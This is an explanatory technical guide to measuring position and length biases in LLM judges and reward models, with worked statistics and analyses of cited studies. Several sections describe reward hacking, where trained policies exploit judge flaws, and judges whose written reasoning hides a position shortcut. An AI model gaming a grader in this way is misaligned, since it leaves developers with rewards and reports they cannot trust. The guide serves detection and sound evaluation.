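# How to detect position and length shortcuts in reward models and AI judges

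## What is a shortcut in a reward model, and why can accuracy miss it?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that estimates how good another model's output is. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, use reward models to grade answers during training because there are far more than people could grade. The training procedure then makes highly graded behaviour more frequent. Researchers also use language models as graders outside training, for instance to rank competing chatbots. Either kind of grader can have a shortcut, such as favouring the first or the longer answer over the better one. The usual test of a grader is its accuracy, the share of comparisons it gets right, but accuracy can stay high even when the shortcut determines many of its choices.

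### Judges, scalar reward models and gold labels

A judge is a language model that compares or scores answers. Most of the judges discussed here compare two answers. In the standard set-up, described in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026), each training example has a prompt, two candidate answers and a label for the better one. The judge writes out its reasoning and ends with a verdict, A or B. When developers use a judge's output as a training reward, they call the judge a generative reward model.

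The label, also called the gold label, records which answer in the pair is really better. It may come from people or from a checkable solution. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) built their labels without annotators. For maths prompts, the worse answer was one that failed to reach the known solution; for chat prompts, it was a model's reply to a deliberately distorted version of the instruction. Other projects let a model supply the labels, which is cheap but leaves open whether the model's labels are correct. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports on a judge for Indian languages that its developers compared only with model-generated labels, never with the preferences of human speakers.

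A scalar reward model gives one answer at a time a single number, with no written reasoning. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a survey, describe the usual construction: a language model with one extra layer on top that outputs the score. Developers commonly fit it to pairs with the Bradley-Terry model, which turns a difference in scores into a probability:

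P(chosen answer beats rejected answer) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the chosen answer scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the probability is σ(1), or about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to raise this probability across the labelled pairs. A scalar reward model can learn a length shortcut but not a position shortcut, because it scores each answer alone, without a first or second position.

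### The two trainings

Much of the current work trains models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method. For a single prompt, the model produces a group of outputs, eight in the experiments that Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Each output i receives a reward r_i, and the method converts it into an advantage, which measures how far the output stands above or below its own group:

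A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The update then makes outputs with a positive advantage more probable and outputs with a negative advantage less probable. If six of eight outputs earn a reward of 1 and two earn 0, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +0.58 and each failure about −1.73. If all eight earn the same reward, every numerator is zero and the group's rewards contribute nothing to the update.

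Developers use the same method to train the judge and to train the policy, the model they ultimately want to improve. During its own training, the judge earns a reward of 1 when its verdict matches the gold label and 0 when it does not, which is the rule that Hong and colleagues give for the dominant approach. The policy instead writes answers, and its reward is the score that the finished judge or reward model gives them, without any gold label.

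Liu and colleagues measured how well judges agreed with gold labels, then trained three policies on fresh prompts with the judges' scores as reward. A large model, gpt-oss-120b, supplied the gold labels for smaller judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Fine-tuning greatly narrowed the gap in agreement between judges that reasoned in writing and judges that only output a score, but the policies trained against them still diverged widely. With the score-only judges, the reward kept rising while gpt-oss-120b's scores for the answers fell. A judge's result on a fixed test set was therefore a poor guide to its value as a source of reward, because training rewards the policy for exploiting any flaw left in the judge.

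### How correct labels can teach the wrong rule

A shortcut is a surface feature, such as position or length, that a model uses in place of quality because the feature predicted reward in training. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) formalize this in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* by dividing an answer's features into those that reflect what people want and spurious ones, such as wordiness or an agreeable tone. If a spurious feature tends to accompany the chosen answer in the training pairs, the model can reduce its training error by tracking that feature. Its accuracy then holds up on new pairs from the same source but drops sharply on pairs where the feature no longer accompanies the better answer.

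A pairwise judge trained with GRPO can learn to favour the first answer if the training data usually puts the better answer first. Suppose the better answer comes first in nine pairs out of ten, and the judge is undecided on a pair, so four of its eight sampled judgements choose the first answer and four choose the second. Nine times in ten, the four that chose the first answer are rewarded. The reasons given in those judgements vary from pair to pair (an arithmetic slip in one, a missed instruction in another), but they all choose the first answer, so training reinforces that choice across the whole dataset. If the better answer came first in half the pairs, the pushes towards the first and second positions would roughly cancel.

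Every label in this dataset is correct, but the rewards fit two rules, "choose the better answer" and "mostly choose the first", and the second takes much less computation. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) produced such a shortcut with entirely correct labels by training language models on maths questions whose right option was always A.

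Position also seems easy to learn. In *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) studied how BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models, learn to find an answer in a passage. They built training sets on which three shortcuts all worked: taking the answer from the first sentence, taking it from the sentence most similar to the question, and taking the only phrase of the right type (the only date, say). They then tested the models on examples where only one of the three still worked. On both datasets, the models did best where position was the valid shortcut, and their scores on those examples climbed steeply within the first several hundred training steps. The result is suggestive at most, because position in a passage differs from position in a judge's prompt and these models are tiny by present standards. The models learned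 a mixture of shortcuts, though, and a real judge probably also relies on position only some of the time.

Some of that lean may predate the judge's training. A bias is inherited if it comes from the base model, the language model developers start from, and learned if it appears during training. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which used ready-made models as judges, the first answer won the majority on 21 of 29 questions (72%) with GPT-4o-mini and on 17 of 29 (59%) with GPT-4.1-mini. Only the 72% clearly differs from an even split, and 29 questions are too few to establish that the two models differ.

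Reward training does not necessarily remove an inherited bias. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from two families of base model, Llama and Gemma, with identical preference data and settings. The Llama-based models gave higher scores to words about individual achievement, and the Gemma-based models to words about relationships. The researchers traced this difference to the probabilities the base models had assigned to those words before reward training. Their evidence concerns values and leaves open whether a preference for the first slot is equally durable. The tendency to choose option A that Mishra and colleagues recorded, by contrast, emerged during training.

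Balancing the order of the training pairs keeps training from rewarding a position shortcut, but it may not remove a position bias that the base model already had. To tell a learned shortcut from an existing bias, a developer has to measure the base model's position bias before training.

### A judge that always picks the first answer

A judge that ignores the text and always picks the first answer has an accuracy equal to the share of pairs in which the better answer comes first. It scores 100% if the better answer is always first, 90% if it is first in nine pairs out of ten, and 50%, the same as random guessing, if the order is balanced.

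A partial shortcut is harder to recognise. Let p be the share of pairs with the better answer first, q the accuracy of the judge when it actually reads the answers, and s the share of pairs on which it falls back on position. If the fallback strikes pairs at random, and if careful reading works equally well in both orders, then

accuracy = s × p + (1 − s) × q

The table compares three judges: one that always picks the first answer, one that always reads both answers and is right 80% of the time, and one that chooses by position in 40% of pairs and reads the rest with the same 80% accuracy.

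| Better answer stands first in | Always picks first | Always reads (80% skill) | Falls back on position in 40% of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| all pairs | 100% | 80% | 88% |
| nine pairs in ten | 90% | 80% | 84% |
| half the pairs | 50% | 80% | 68% |

The shortcut raises accuracy in the first two rows, as it does whenever p is larger than q. The judge's average reward in training is its accuracy on the training pairs, so a skewed dataset rewards the judge for using the shortcut instead of reading the answers. A developer who tested on pairs with the same skew would see accuracy improve steadily and might well select the worst of the three judges.

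Balancing the order removes the inflation but doesn't reveal whether the judge uses the shortcut. A score of 68% could belong to the judge in the last column or to a judge without the shortcut that is right 68% of the time. Published accuracies often don't distinguish the two. Following earlier practice, Whitehouse and colleagues report results over a single random ordering of each pair on three of their five benchmarks, and require a correct verdict in both orders on the other two.

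Real datasets can be unintentionally skewed towards one position. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected human preferences on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. Excluding ties, the annotators preferred answer A in 58% to 64% of judgements on every criterion except safety, so a judge that always picked the first answer would be right that often. A test can also be completely skewed. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) corrects an earlier accuracy of 94.9%, most of which reflected order, because the test had always shown the preferred reply first. The same failure can affect judges of images. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) notes that if an evaluator does well in the standard order but collapses when the two candidates are swapped, the reward it supplies for training depends on input order.

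### Why length is the harder case

An answer's position carries no information about its quality. Swapping two answers changes neither of them, so a sound judge should choose the same answer after the swap. Position can predict the gold label only because of how the pairs were collected or arranged. A developer can break that link by randomising the order or, as Whitehouse and colleagues did, by putting both orders of every pair in the same training batch.

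A longer answer may contain a step or a warning that the reader needs, and shortening it changes more than its length. Some preference for length is therefore legitimate, but it is hard to say how much. Mikhailov and colleagues compared judges with human annotators and found that ten of their twelve judges favoured longer answers more often than the annotators did. By that standard, a judge's preference for length is suspect only to the extent that it exceeds the human rate. But the human rate is an uncertain standard. Pan and colleagues cite earlier work in which annotators preferred longer answers and reinforcement learning then optimised for length. If length itself partly influenced the annotators' choices, a judge that matched them perfectly would have learned the same bias.

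### What a practitioner can observe

Anyone who can run a judge can choose which pairs to show it, and in which order, and collect its verdicts. Some judges also give scores, which are more sensitive than verdicts because a bias towards one position may narrow the gap between two answers' scores without changing which one the judge prefers. Developers who train their own judge can save checkpoints, which are copies of the model at successive points in training, and test each one on the same pairs. Customers who rent a judge usually don't have access to its checkpoints.

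Most judges also write out their reasoning, but this reasoning is weak evidence about shortcuts. Pan and colleagues describe experiments in which reinforcement learning made models exploit a spurious cue more often without making them mention it more often. Mikhailov and colleagues found that judges can write rationales that fit their own verdicts well even where the verdicts contradict human preferences. A judge that picks an answer because it comes first will typically praise its clarity or completeness, so detecting the shortcut requires comparing many verdicts with the positions of the answers.

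## How do you measure whether a judge's choices follow answer position?

The simplest measure is the first-choice rate, the share of comparisons in which the judge picks the answer shown first. Computing it takes only the verdicts and the order of the answers. Couch (2025), in *Exploring Biases in GPT-4o, Claude, and Qwen2.5 Judgements*, found that all three judges chose the first answer about 75% of the time. An unbiased judge can produce nearly the same rate if the better answer usually comes first, so interpreting the rate requires some knowledge of where the better answers were placed.

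### Three measures and how they are related

Let f be the first-choice rate. The prediction-position correlation is the correlation, over answers shown, between being shown first and being preferred. To compute it, give every answer two marks: X is 1 if the answer came first and 0 if it came second, and Y is 1 if the judge preferred it and 0 if not. Each comparison contributes one first answer and one preferred answer, so X and Y both have a mean of 1/2 and a variance of 1/4. The share of answers with both marks equal to 1 is f/2, because only half of all answers come first. The correlation is the covariance divided by the common variance:

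correlation = (f/2 − 1/4) / (1/4) = 2f − 1

A judge that always picks the first answer has a correlation of +1, one that always picks the second has −1, and one that picks each equally often has 0. Couch's 75% corresponds to 0.50. The formula assumes that the judge always picks a winner. If the judge can declare ties, the simplest option is to leave them out and report how many there were.

The order gap also uses the gold labels. Let a₁ be the judge's accuracy when the better answer is first and a₂ its accuracy when the better answer is second:

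order gap = a₁ − a₂

A judge picks the first answer in two situations: when the better answer is first and it judges correctly, and when the better answer is second and it makes a mistake. If the better answer is first in exactly half the comparisons, then

f = ½ a₁ + ½ (1 − a₂), which rearranges to 2f − 1 = a₁ − a₂

Showing every pair in both orders guarantees this even split. The first-choice rate, the correlation and the order gap then carry the same information, so a developer needs only one of them. A developer without gold labels can therefore compute the order gap from f, which doesn't depend on the labels.

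The judge described earlier chooses the first answer by position in 40% of pairs and reads the rest with 80% accuracy. Its accuracy is 88% when the better answer comes first but only 0.60 × 0.80 = 48% when the better answer comes second, because it then chooses correctly only in pairs it reads. Over both orders, its first-choice rate is 70%, and its correlation and order gap are both 0.40. A judge with the same overall accuracy but without the shortcut has an order gap of zero. The first judge's order gap equals the share of pairs it decides by position, but only because it always falls back on the same position.

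### What happens when the better answer is usually first

Now suppose the developer keeps the order in which the pairs arrived, and the better answer comes first in a share p of them. The first-choice rate becomes

f = p × a₁ + (1 − p) × (1 − a₂)

Suppose the first answer is better in 90% of pairs (p = 0.9), and a judge is 80% accurate whether the better answer comes first or second. The judge picks the first answer 74% of the time (f = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74) because the first answer is often better. Its correlation is 0.48, but its order gap is zero.

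Writing a for the average of a₁ and a₂, a little algebra separates the two influences:

correlation = order gap + (2p − 1) × (2a − 1)

The last term comes entirely from the placement of the better answers. It is zero if they are split evenly between the two positions (p = 0.5) or if the judge does no better than guessing (a = 0.5). Otherwise it grows with the judge's skill, so on a skewed dataset a better judge looks more biased. A perfect judge has a correlation of 2p − 1, which is 0.80 in this example.

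A real bias can also be hidden when the better answer appears in one position more often than the other. Suppose the better answer is first in 70% of pairs, and the judge is 65% accurate when it is first and 85% accurate when it is second. The judge favors the second answer, with an order gap of −20 points. But it chooses the first answer in 0.7 × 0.65 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 50% of pairs, so a developer who checked only that rate could conclude that the judge has no position bias.

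One remedy is to condition on the gold position by computing accuracy separately for pairs with the better answer first and pairs with it second, as the order gap does by definition. On a skewed dataset, however, one of the two groups is small, which makes the order gap less precise. With 1,000 pairs and an accuracy of 80%, its standard error is 4.2 percentage points if the pairs are split 900 to 100 and 2.5 if they are split 500 to 500. The two groups may also differ in difficulty, in which case an unbiased judge would show an order gap. For example, if the first position usually held one model's answers, the pairs that model won might be easier to judge than those it lost.

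Balancing the order avoids both problems. A developer can toss a coin for each pair, which makes the better answer equally likely to appear in either position, or show every pair in both orders. Tossing a coin requires only one judgement per pair. Showing both orders requires two, but it makes the balance exact and compares each pair with itself, so differences in difficulty cancel.

### How many comparisons are enough?

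If a developer judges N pairs once each in random order, the standard error of the first-choice rate is

SE(f) = √(f × (1 − f) / N)

The standard error of the correlation is twice the standard error of f, or about 1/√N when f is near one half. With 100 comparisons it is 0.10, so a correlation of 0.15 could easily be chance. Detecting a correlation of 0.05 at two standard errors takes about 1,600 comparisons.

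This formula is wrong for pairs judged in both orders, because the two verdicts on a pair are not independent. If the judge prefers the same answer both times, it must pick the first position once and the second position once, so the pair contributes no evidence of a lean in either direction. Only the pairs whose verdict depends on order matter. Let F be the number of pairs on which the judge picked the first position both times, S the number on which it picked the second position both times, and N the number of pairs. Then

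correlation = (F − S) / N

SE(correlation) = √((F + S)/N − ((F − S)/N)²) / √N

Suppose a judge sees 400 pairs in both orders. It picks the first position both times on 60 pairs, the second position both times on 30, and the same answer both times on the other 310. The correlation is (60 − 30)/400 = 0.075, with a standard error of 0.023. Judging each pair only once, in random order, would take about 1,800 judgements to reach the same precision, compared with the 800 used here.

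McNemar's test, a standard method for comparing two proportions measured on the same items, checks whether the lean could be chance by comparing F with S. If a judge has no overall lean, F behaves like the number of heads in F + S tosses of a fair coin. Here F is 60 out of 90 order-dependent pairs, when 45 would be expected with a standard deviation of 4.7. The probability of a split at least this uneven is about 0.002. For small counts, the exact binomial probability is safer than the normal approximation.

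The unit of analysis must be the answer pair. A developer who runs a judge 50 times on each of 30 pairs has 1,500 verdicts but only 30 independent pairs. Treating the verdicts as independent can make a quirk of a few pairs look like a general bias.

### Lists of more than two answers

When a judge ranks several answers at once, you can correlate each answer's position with the rank it received, counting 1 as the best rank. A positive correlation means that earlier answers tend to rank higher. With two answers, the correlation for a single comparison is +1 if the judge picks the first answer and −1 if it picks the second, so the average over many comparisons is again 2f − 1.

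In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026), GPT-5.2 ranked the answers of five models to 3,000 questions. The researchers collected five rankings per question, shuffling the answers before each call. The correlation between position and rank was 0.047 across the 15,000 rankings. With the same correlation in a comparison of two answers, a judge would choose the answer shown first about 52.4% of the time.

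The effect is small but almost certainly real. If position had no influence, the correlation within one shuffled list of k answers would have a variance of 1/(k − 1), or 1/4 for five answers. The standard error over 15,000 lists is therefore 0.5/√15,000, about 0.004, and the observed value is more than 11 times as large. Because the order was random on every call, position did not systematically help any model, although it could still affect individual rankings.

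A single correlation can miss some position effects. A judge that favours both the first and the last answer over those in the middle may have a correlation near zero, because the two preferences offset each other. Sana and colleagues therefore also report the probability that the answer in each position ranks top. Without a position effect, this would be 20% for every position, but they found a range from 17.9% to 22.4%.

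### Accuracy in the original and the reversed order

Published order tests often use a different design. The researchers measure accuracy with the pairs in their original order, swap every pair, and measure it again. The difference between the two accuracies resembles an order gap, but the two are equal only if the better answer always came first in the original order. If it came first in a share p of pairs, then

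original accuracy − reversed accuracy = (2p − 1) × order gap

On a benchmark where the better answer comes first half the time, 2p − 1 is zero and the test detects nothing, because even a judge that always picks the first answer would score 50% in both orders. On any other benchmark, the difference gives a minimum for the size of the order gap, but the sign of the difference is meaningful only if the reader knows which position usually held the better answer.

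In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested several judges on six benchmarks, with the answers in each fixed order and in a random mixture of the two orders. On PPE-IFEval, which tests whether a judge can tell which answer follows the prompt's checkable instructions, the judge RRM-7B scored 29.6% in one order, 75.8% in the other and 51.0% in the mixture. A developer who saw only the mixture score would conclude that the judge was guessing, and would miss that much of its behaviour followed a fixed preference for one position.

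Xu and colleagues don't specify which position held the better answers, so their figures don't show which position RRM-7B chose more often. The figures do show a bias, with an order gap of at least 46.2 points in one direction or the other. If the better answer always occupied the same position, RRM-7B chose one position in about 73% of comparisons.

RRM-7B's accuracy averaged 52.7% over the two orders. A judge with that average can't have an order gap above 94.6 points, because neither accuracy can exceed 100%. For the difference to reach 46.2 points, the better answer must have been in the same position in roughly three quarters of the pairs or more. PPE-IFEval, as used in this test, was therefore skewed enough to expose a position bias in other judges too.

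That matters for Rubric-ARM, a judge built by Xu and colleagues that writes a list of criteria before comparing the answers. Its accuracy on PPE-IFEval was 71.8% in one order and 71.0% in the other. Given the minimum skew, its order gap was probably below 2 points, sampling error aside. On IFBench, where RRM-7B scored 30.2% and 74.2%, the same calculation puts Rubric-ARM's gap below about 3.5 points. On the other four benchmarks, RRM-7B's accuracy changed by only 8 to 12 points, which reveals little about where the better answers appeared, so small differences for Rubric-ARM are weaker evidence of a small order gap.

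Xu and colleagues summarise each judge by its "variation", the highest minus the lowest of the three accuracies, averaged over the benchmarks. The variation is 22.1 points for RRM-7B and 1.3 for Rubric-ARM. This measure can't be negative, so sampling noise alone makes it positive. For Rubric-ARM, the signed difference in accuracy between the two fixed orders is positive on two benchmarks and negative on four, and averages about half a point, which is consistent with noise around zero. For RRM-7B, the difference has the same sign on every benchmark.

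The researchers attribute part of Rubric-ARM's stability to shuffling the answers during the judge's training. That is plausible, but they didn't test a version trained without shuffling. Rubric-RM, an earlier judge that also uses written criteria but was trained without reinforcement learning, varied by only 2.5 points, so the criteria may account for much of the stability.

### When the better answer's position is known

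*Auto-Rubric as Reward* applies the same design to judges of images, using HPDv3, a dataset of human preferences. The preferred image's position is easier to establish here, because HPDv3 lists that image first in its annotated pairs. If the test kept that order, as its description suggests, the order gap is the difference between the original and reversed accuracies. The first-choice rates and shares of errors below are calculated from the two accuracies on that assumption.

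| Judge | Accuracy, better image first | Accuracy, better image second | Order gap | First-choice rate | Share of errors made with better image second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.5% | 49.9% | 34.6 points | 67.3% | 76% |
| GPT-5 | 88.7% | 56.1% | 32.6 points | 66.3% | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 61.5% | 30.2 points | 65.1% | 82% |

All three judges strongly favoured the first image. Testing Gemini 3.1 Pro only in the original order would have given an accuracy of 91.7%, but its average over both orders was 76.6%.

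The last column suggests that capability doesn't reduce position bias, even though the order gap is slightly smaller for the more accurate judges. An accurate judge makes fewer errors and so has less room for an order gap. With an average accuracy a above one half, the gap can't exceed 2 × (1 − a), which is 65.6 points for Qwen3-VL-8B and 46.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro's gap was a larger fraction of its limit, and a larger share of its mistakes occurred when the better image came second. Order gaps are therefore hard to compare between judges of different accuracy, or between an easy benchmark and a hard one, unless the accuracies are reported with them.

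The same caution applies to attempts to reduce position bias. Giving the judges automatically written criteria reduced the order gaps by 2 to 4 points. Adding examples of human preferences with reasons cut them to between 8.9 and 10.3 points. Average accuracy also rose sharply, to 90.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so part of the reduction came from the judges making fewer mistakes overall. About 74% of that judge's remaining mistakes still occurred when the better image was second, down from 82%.

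### Why *The Coin Flip Judge?* can't separate position from quality

*The Coin Flip Judge?* uses the label "A" in two ways, so the counts mentioned earlier, such as 21 of 29 questions for GPT-4o-mini, may not be first-choice rates. In the definition of the paper's position measure, A is the answer presented first. In the discussion of limitations, A is the answer written by GPT-4o-mini and B is the one written by GPT-4o.

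Each judge compared the two answers to each question 50 times, and the described procedure randomised the order across trials, so each order should have appeared about 25 times per question. If A meant the first position, a judge that consistently preferred one answer would return A in about half the trials and B in the other half, because that answer would be first only about half the time. But GPT-4o-mini returned the same label in all 50 trials on 11 questions, A on ten of them and B on one. With randomised order and A as the first position, the judge would have had to ignore the text completely on those 11 questions, and to prefer the second position on one of them.

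It is much more likely that A stood for the same answer throughout. In that case, the 21 questions are those on which GPT-4o-mini preferred its own answer to GPT-4o's, and the count carries no information about position. If the order was also fixed, with GPT-4o-mini's answer always first, the effects of position and authorship can't be separated. The paper acknowledges that a preference for its own answers could explain part of GPT-4o-mini's result. On either reading, the 72% can't be used to estimate position bias.

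The claim that 24 of the 29 questions show significant position bias for both judges has a similar problem. It rests on a test of whether the 50 verdicts on a question differ from an even split between A and B. If A and B are fixed answers, this test would flag an unbiased judge that always chose the better answer as biased on every question.

If the raw trials record answer order, one could compare, for each question, how often GPT-4o-mini's answer won when it came first and when it came second. The average difference across the 29 questions would measure position bias, because the two answers would be the same in both orders. The paper doesn't report this breakdown.

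### Biases that cancel out

Even in a perfectly balanced test, all three measures can miss position effects because they record only the net preference for one position. Suppose a judge sees 400 pairs in both orders. It picks the first position twice on 100 pairs, the second position twice on another 100, and the same answer in both orders on the remaining 200. Answer order determined the winner on half the pairs, but the first-choice rate is 50%, the correlation and order gap are zero, and McNemar's test, which compares 100 with 100, finds no difference.

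This could happen if a judge favoured the first answer in short conversations and the second in long coding tasks. It could also happen without any systematic preference, if the judge guessed on half the pairs and its guesses happened to split this way.

For one judge that Xu and colleagues tested, a version of RM-R1-7B built on a DeepSeek model, position effects may partly cancel across benchmarks. Changing from the second fixed order to the first raised its accuracy by 9.9 points on InfoBench and lowered it by 7.4 points on IFBench. Across all six benchmarks, the signed differences average 1.9 points and their absolute values average 5.7. This evidence is only suggestive, because the better answers may have been in different positions in different benchmarks, which would reverse the sign even if the judge behaved the same way.

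A developer can look for such biases by computing the order gap separately for each type of task, or separately for close and clear-cut pairs. This works only if the chosen groups match how the judge's position bias varies. The developer can avoid guessing the right groups by counting every pair whose winner changes with the order, whichever position benefits.

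## What does judging every pair in both orders reveal?

The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the winner changes when the order is swapped. Unlike the first-choice rate and the order gap, it counts preferences for either position, so opposite biases can't cancel out. But guessing also produces flips, so a high flip rate alone doesn't establish a bias.

### The four outcomes of a swapped pair

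If the judge must pick a winner and the developer has gold labels, each pair has one of four outcomes.

| Outcome | Verdict when the better answer is first | Verdict when the better answer is second | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right twice | right | right | R |
| Wrong twice | wrong | wrong | W |
| First answer twice | right | wrong | F |
| Second answer twice | wrong | right | S |

The four shares add up to 1, and the usual measures follow from them:

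accuracy with the better answer first = R + F

accuracy with the better answer second = R + S

position-consistent accuracy = R

flip rate = F + S

order gap = F − S

average accuracy over both orders = R + (F + S)/2

The sign of the order gap gives the direction of the bias. Average accuracy can hide a shortcut, as the last formula shows. The judge is right once and wrong once on a flipped pair, so the pair always earns half credit.

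The judge described earlier picks the first answer by position in 40% of pairs and judges the rest with 80% accuracy, so its average accuracy is 68%. Its four shares are R = 48%, W = 12%, F = 40% and S = 0. A judge that never flips and is right on 68% of pairs has the same average accuracy, but its position-consistent accuracy is 68% instead of 48%.

Position-consistent accuracy also has a different chance level, because a judge that guesses each verdict at random will pick the better answer in both orders on 25% of pairs. A judge that always picks the first answer will score 0%. A score of 25% can therefore mean pure guessing, even though it would be far below the 50% chance level on an ordinary accuracy test.

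A developer has to store the two verdicts on each pair together to calculate R, the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders, because the accuracies in the two orders only limit its range. R can't exceed the smaller accuracy or fall below the sum of the two minus 1. If a judge is 80% accurate in each order, R could be anywhere from 60%, with a flip rate of 40%, to 80%, with a flip rate of zero.

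Without gold labels, a developer can't tell whether a judge that picks the same answer in both orders is correct, but can still count how often its verdict changes with the order. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports this for three judges on a sample of 1,120 answer pairs. The verdicts in the two orders were inconsistent on 25.3% of pairs for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen-3-4B-Instruct-2507 and 76.2% for Llama3-8B-Instruct.

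Guessing alone can't explain the last figure. A judge that picks between two answers by coin toss gives different verdicts in the two orders half the time. If it can also declare ties, and picks each of the three verdicts equally often, its verdicts differ two thirds of the time, which is the maximum for any judge whose choices don't depend on order. Llama3-8B-Instruct must therefore have favoured a position on at least some pairs. The rate doesn't show which position, and the two lower rates could come from either bias or guessing.

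### A 95% accuracy that came from the order of the replies

The most fully documented hidden order effect occurred in a small evaluator, not a full language-model judge. In *Relational Preference Encoding in Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) tested whether a language model's internal states carry information about human preferences. The model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, is a looped transformer, which passes its internal state through the same layers several times. Kirin left the model unchanged and trained an evaluator of about 5 million parameters to take the model's states for two replies and output one score, which was positive if the first reply was better.

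The evaluator was trained on 50,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences. On 8,552 test pairs, it appeared to be 95.2% accurate. Ordinary reward models trained on the full dataset reach 72% to 75%, and annotators disagree on an estimated 25% to 30% of pairs, so the result needed explaining. The paper's first version argued that the evaluator measured consistency with Ouro's own learned values more than agreement with annotators. It also noted that in many of the apparent errors, annotators had preferred a harmful reply to a refusal.

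The main cause was that the test always showed the human-preferred reply first. For the third version, *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin reran the saved evaluator with each pair in both orders. Accuracy was 94.9% with the preferred reply first and 19.2% with it second. On 75.8% of pairs, the evaluator chose whichever reply came first in both orders.

These three figures determine the rates of all four outcomes. Accuracy with the preferred reply first is R + F, so R is 94.9 − 75.8 = 19.1%. Accuracy with that reply second is R + S, so S is 19.2 − 19.1 = 0.1%. W is the remaining 5.0%.

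| | Right with preferred reply second | Wrong with preferred reply second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with preferred reply first | 19.1% (right twice) | 75.8% (first reply twice) | 94.9% |
| Wrong with preferred reply first | 0.1% (second reply twice) | 5.0% (wrong twice) | 5.1% |
| Total | 19.2% | 80.8% | 100% |

The evaluator's position-consistent accuracy was 19.1%, its flip rate 75.9% and its order gap 75.7 points. Almost every flip favoured the first reply.

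### Splitting a score into content and order

An evaluator that gives scores allows a finer analysis than one that gives only verdicts. Let s(c, r) be the score when the preferred reply c comes first and the rejected reply r second, and let s(r, c) be the score after the swap. Then define

content part = [s(c, r) − s(r, c)] / 2

order part = [s(c, r) + s(r, c)] / 2

The original score is the order part plus the content part, and the swapped score is the order part minus the content part. A positive content part favours the preferred reply wherever it appears, while a positive order part favours whichever reply comes first.

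In the evaluator that Kirin reported, the order part averaged +1.26. For a pair with that order part and a content part of +0.40, the score is 1.66 when the preferred reply comes first, and the evaluator correctly picks it. After the swap, the score is 0.86, which is still positive, so the evaluator again picks the first reply, which is now the wrong one. It can be right in both orders only if the content part is larger than the order part.

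To remove the order part, the developer subtracts each pair's swapped score from its original score and halves the result. The sign of the remaining content part shows which reply the evaluator favours. In the example, the result is (1.66 − 0.86)/2 = 0.40, which means the evaluator correctly favours the preferred reply. It did so on 64.7% of pairs in the test set, which Kirin reports as the evaluator's order-independent accuracy.

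A rough calculation shows that a constant bias toward the first reply explains nearly all of the pattern. In the first version's test, the scores averaged 1.64 with a standard deviation of 1.00. Subtracting the order part of 1.26 leaves an average content part of 0.38. If the order part were the same for every pair and the content parts were normally distributed, the evaluator would be right on 95% of pairs with the preferred reply first, 19% with it second, and 65% after averaging the two orders. The measured figures are 94.9%, 19.2% and 64.7%.

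Averaging scores is more informative than averaging accuracies. The mean of 94.9% and 19.2% is only 57%, because each flipped pair counts as half correct. But the scores on those pairs still contained some information about quality, since the content part favoured the preferred reply on about 60% of them. That information is lost if a judge outputs only A or B.

### Why a swap correlation of −0.94 was reassuring

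The first version included a swap test, in which Kirin computed the correlation across pairs between the scores in the two orders. If an evaluator has no position bias, swapping the replies reverses the sign of the score, so the correlation is −1. The observed correlation was −0.94, which seemed to show that the evaluator treated the two positions almost equally.

A correlation, however, doesn't change when a constant is added to every score. Suppose three pairs have content parts of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0, and each has an order part of 1.26. The scores are 1.46, 1.76 and 2.26 in the original order and 1.06, 0.76 and 0.26 after the swap. The correlation between the two sets of scores is exactly −1, but all six scores are positive, so the reply shown first wins every time.

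If the content and order parts are uncorrelated, then

swap correlation = (variance of order part − variance of content part) / (variance of order part + variance of content part)

A correlation of −0.94 implies that the standard deviation of the order part was only about 18% of the content part's, so the lean towards the first reply was nearly the same on every pair. The correlation doesn't measure how large that lean was, because the average order part doesn't appear in this formula.

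The first version also recorded how often the score changed sign when the replies were swapped, which must happen for the same reply to win in both orders. In the later figures, the sign changed for only about 24% of pairs. The paper correctly attributed this low rate to an offset in the scorer, but it treated the offset as a problem with the metric and recommended the correlation instead. The third version replaces the correlation with order-independent accuracy.

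### The best-looking checkpoint was the most biased

The evaluator went through its training data five times, and Kirin saved a checkpoint after each pass, or epoch. The third version retests all five checkpoints.

| Epoch | Accuracy first reported | Rerun, preferred reply first | Order-independent accuracy | Average order part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.3% | 83.0% | 63.7% | +0.53 |
| 2 | 95.2% | 94.9% | 64.7% | +1.26 |
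| 3 | 89.5% | 88.6% | 65.0% | +0.83 |
| 4 | 67.2% | 67.0% | 65.3% | −0.04 |
| 5 | 62.4% | 63.0% | 65.3% | −0.12 |

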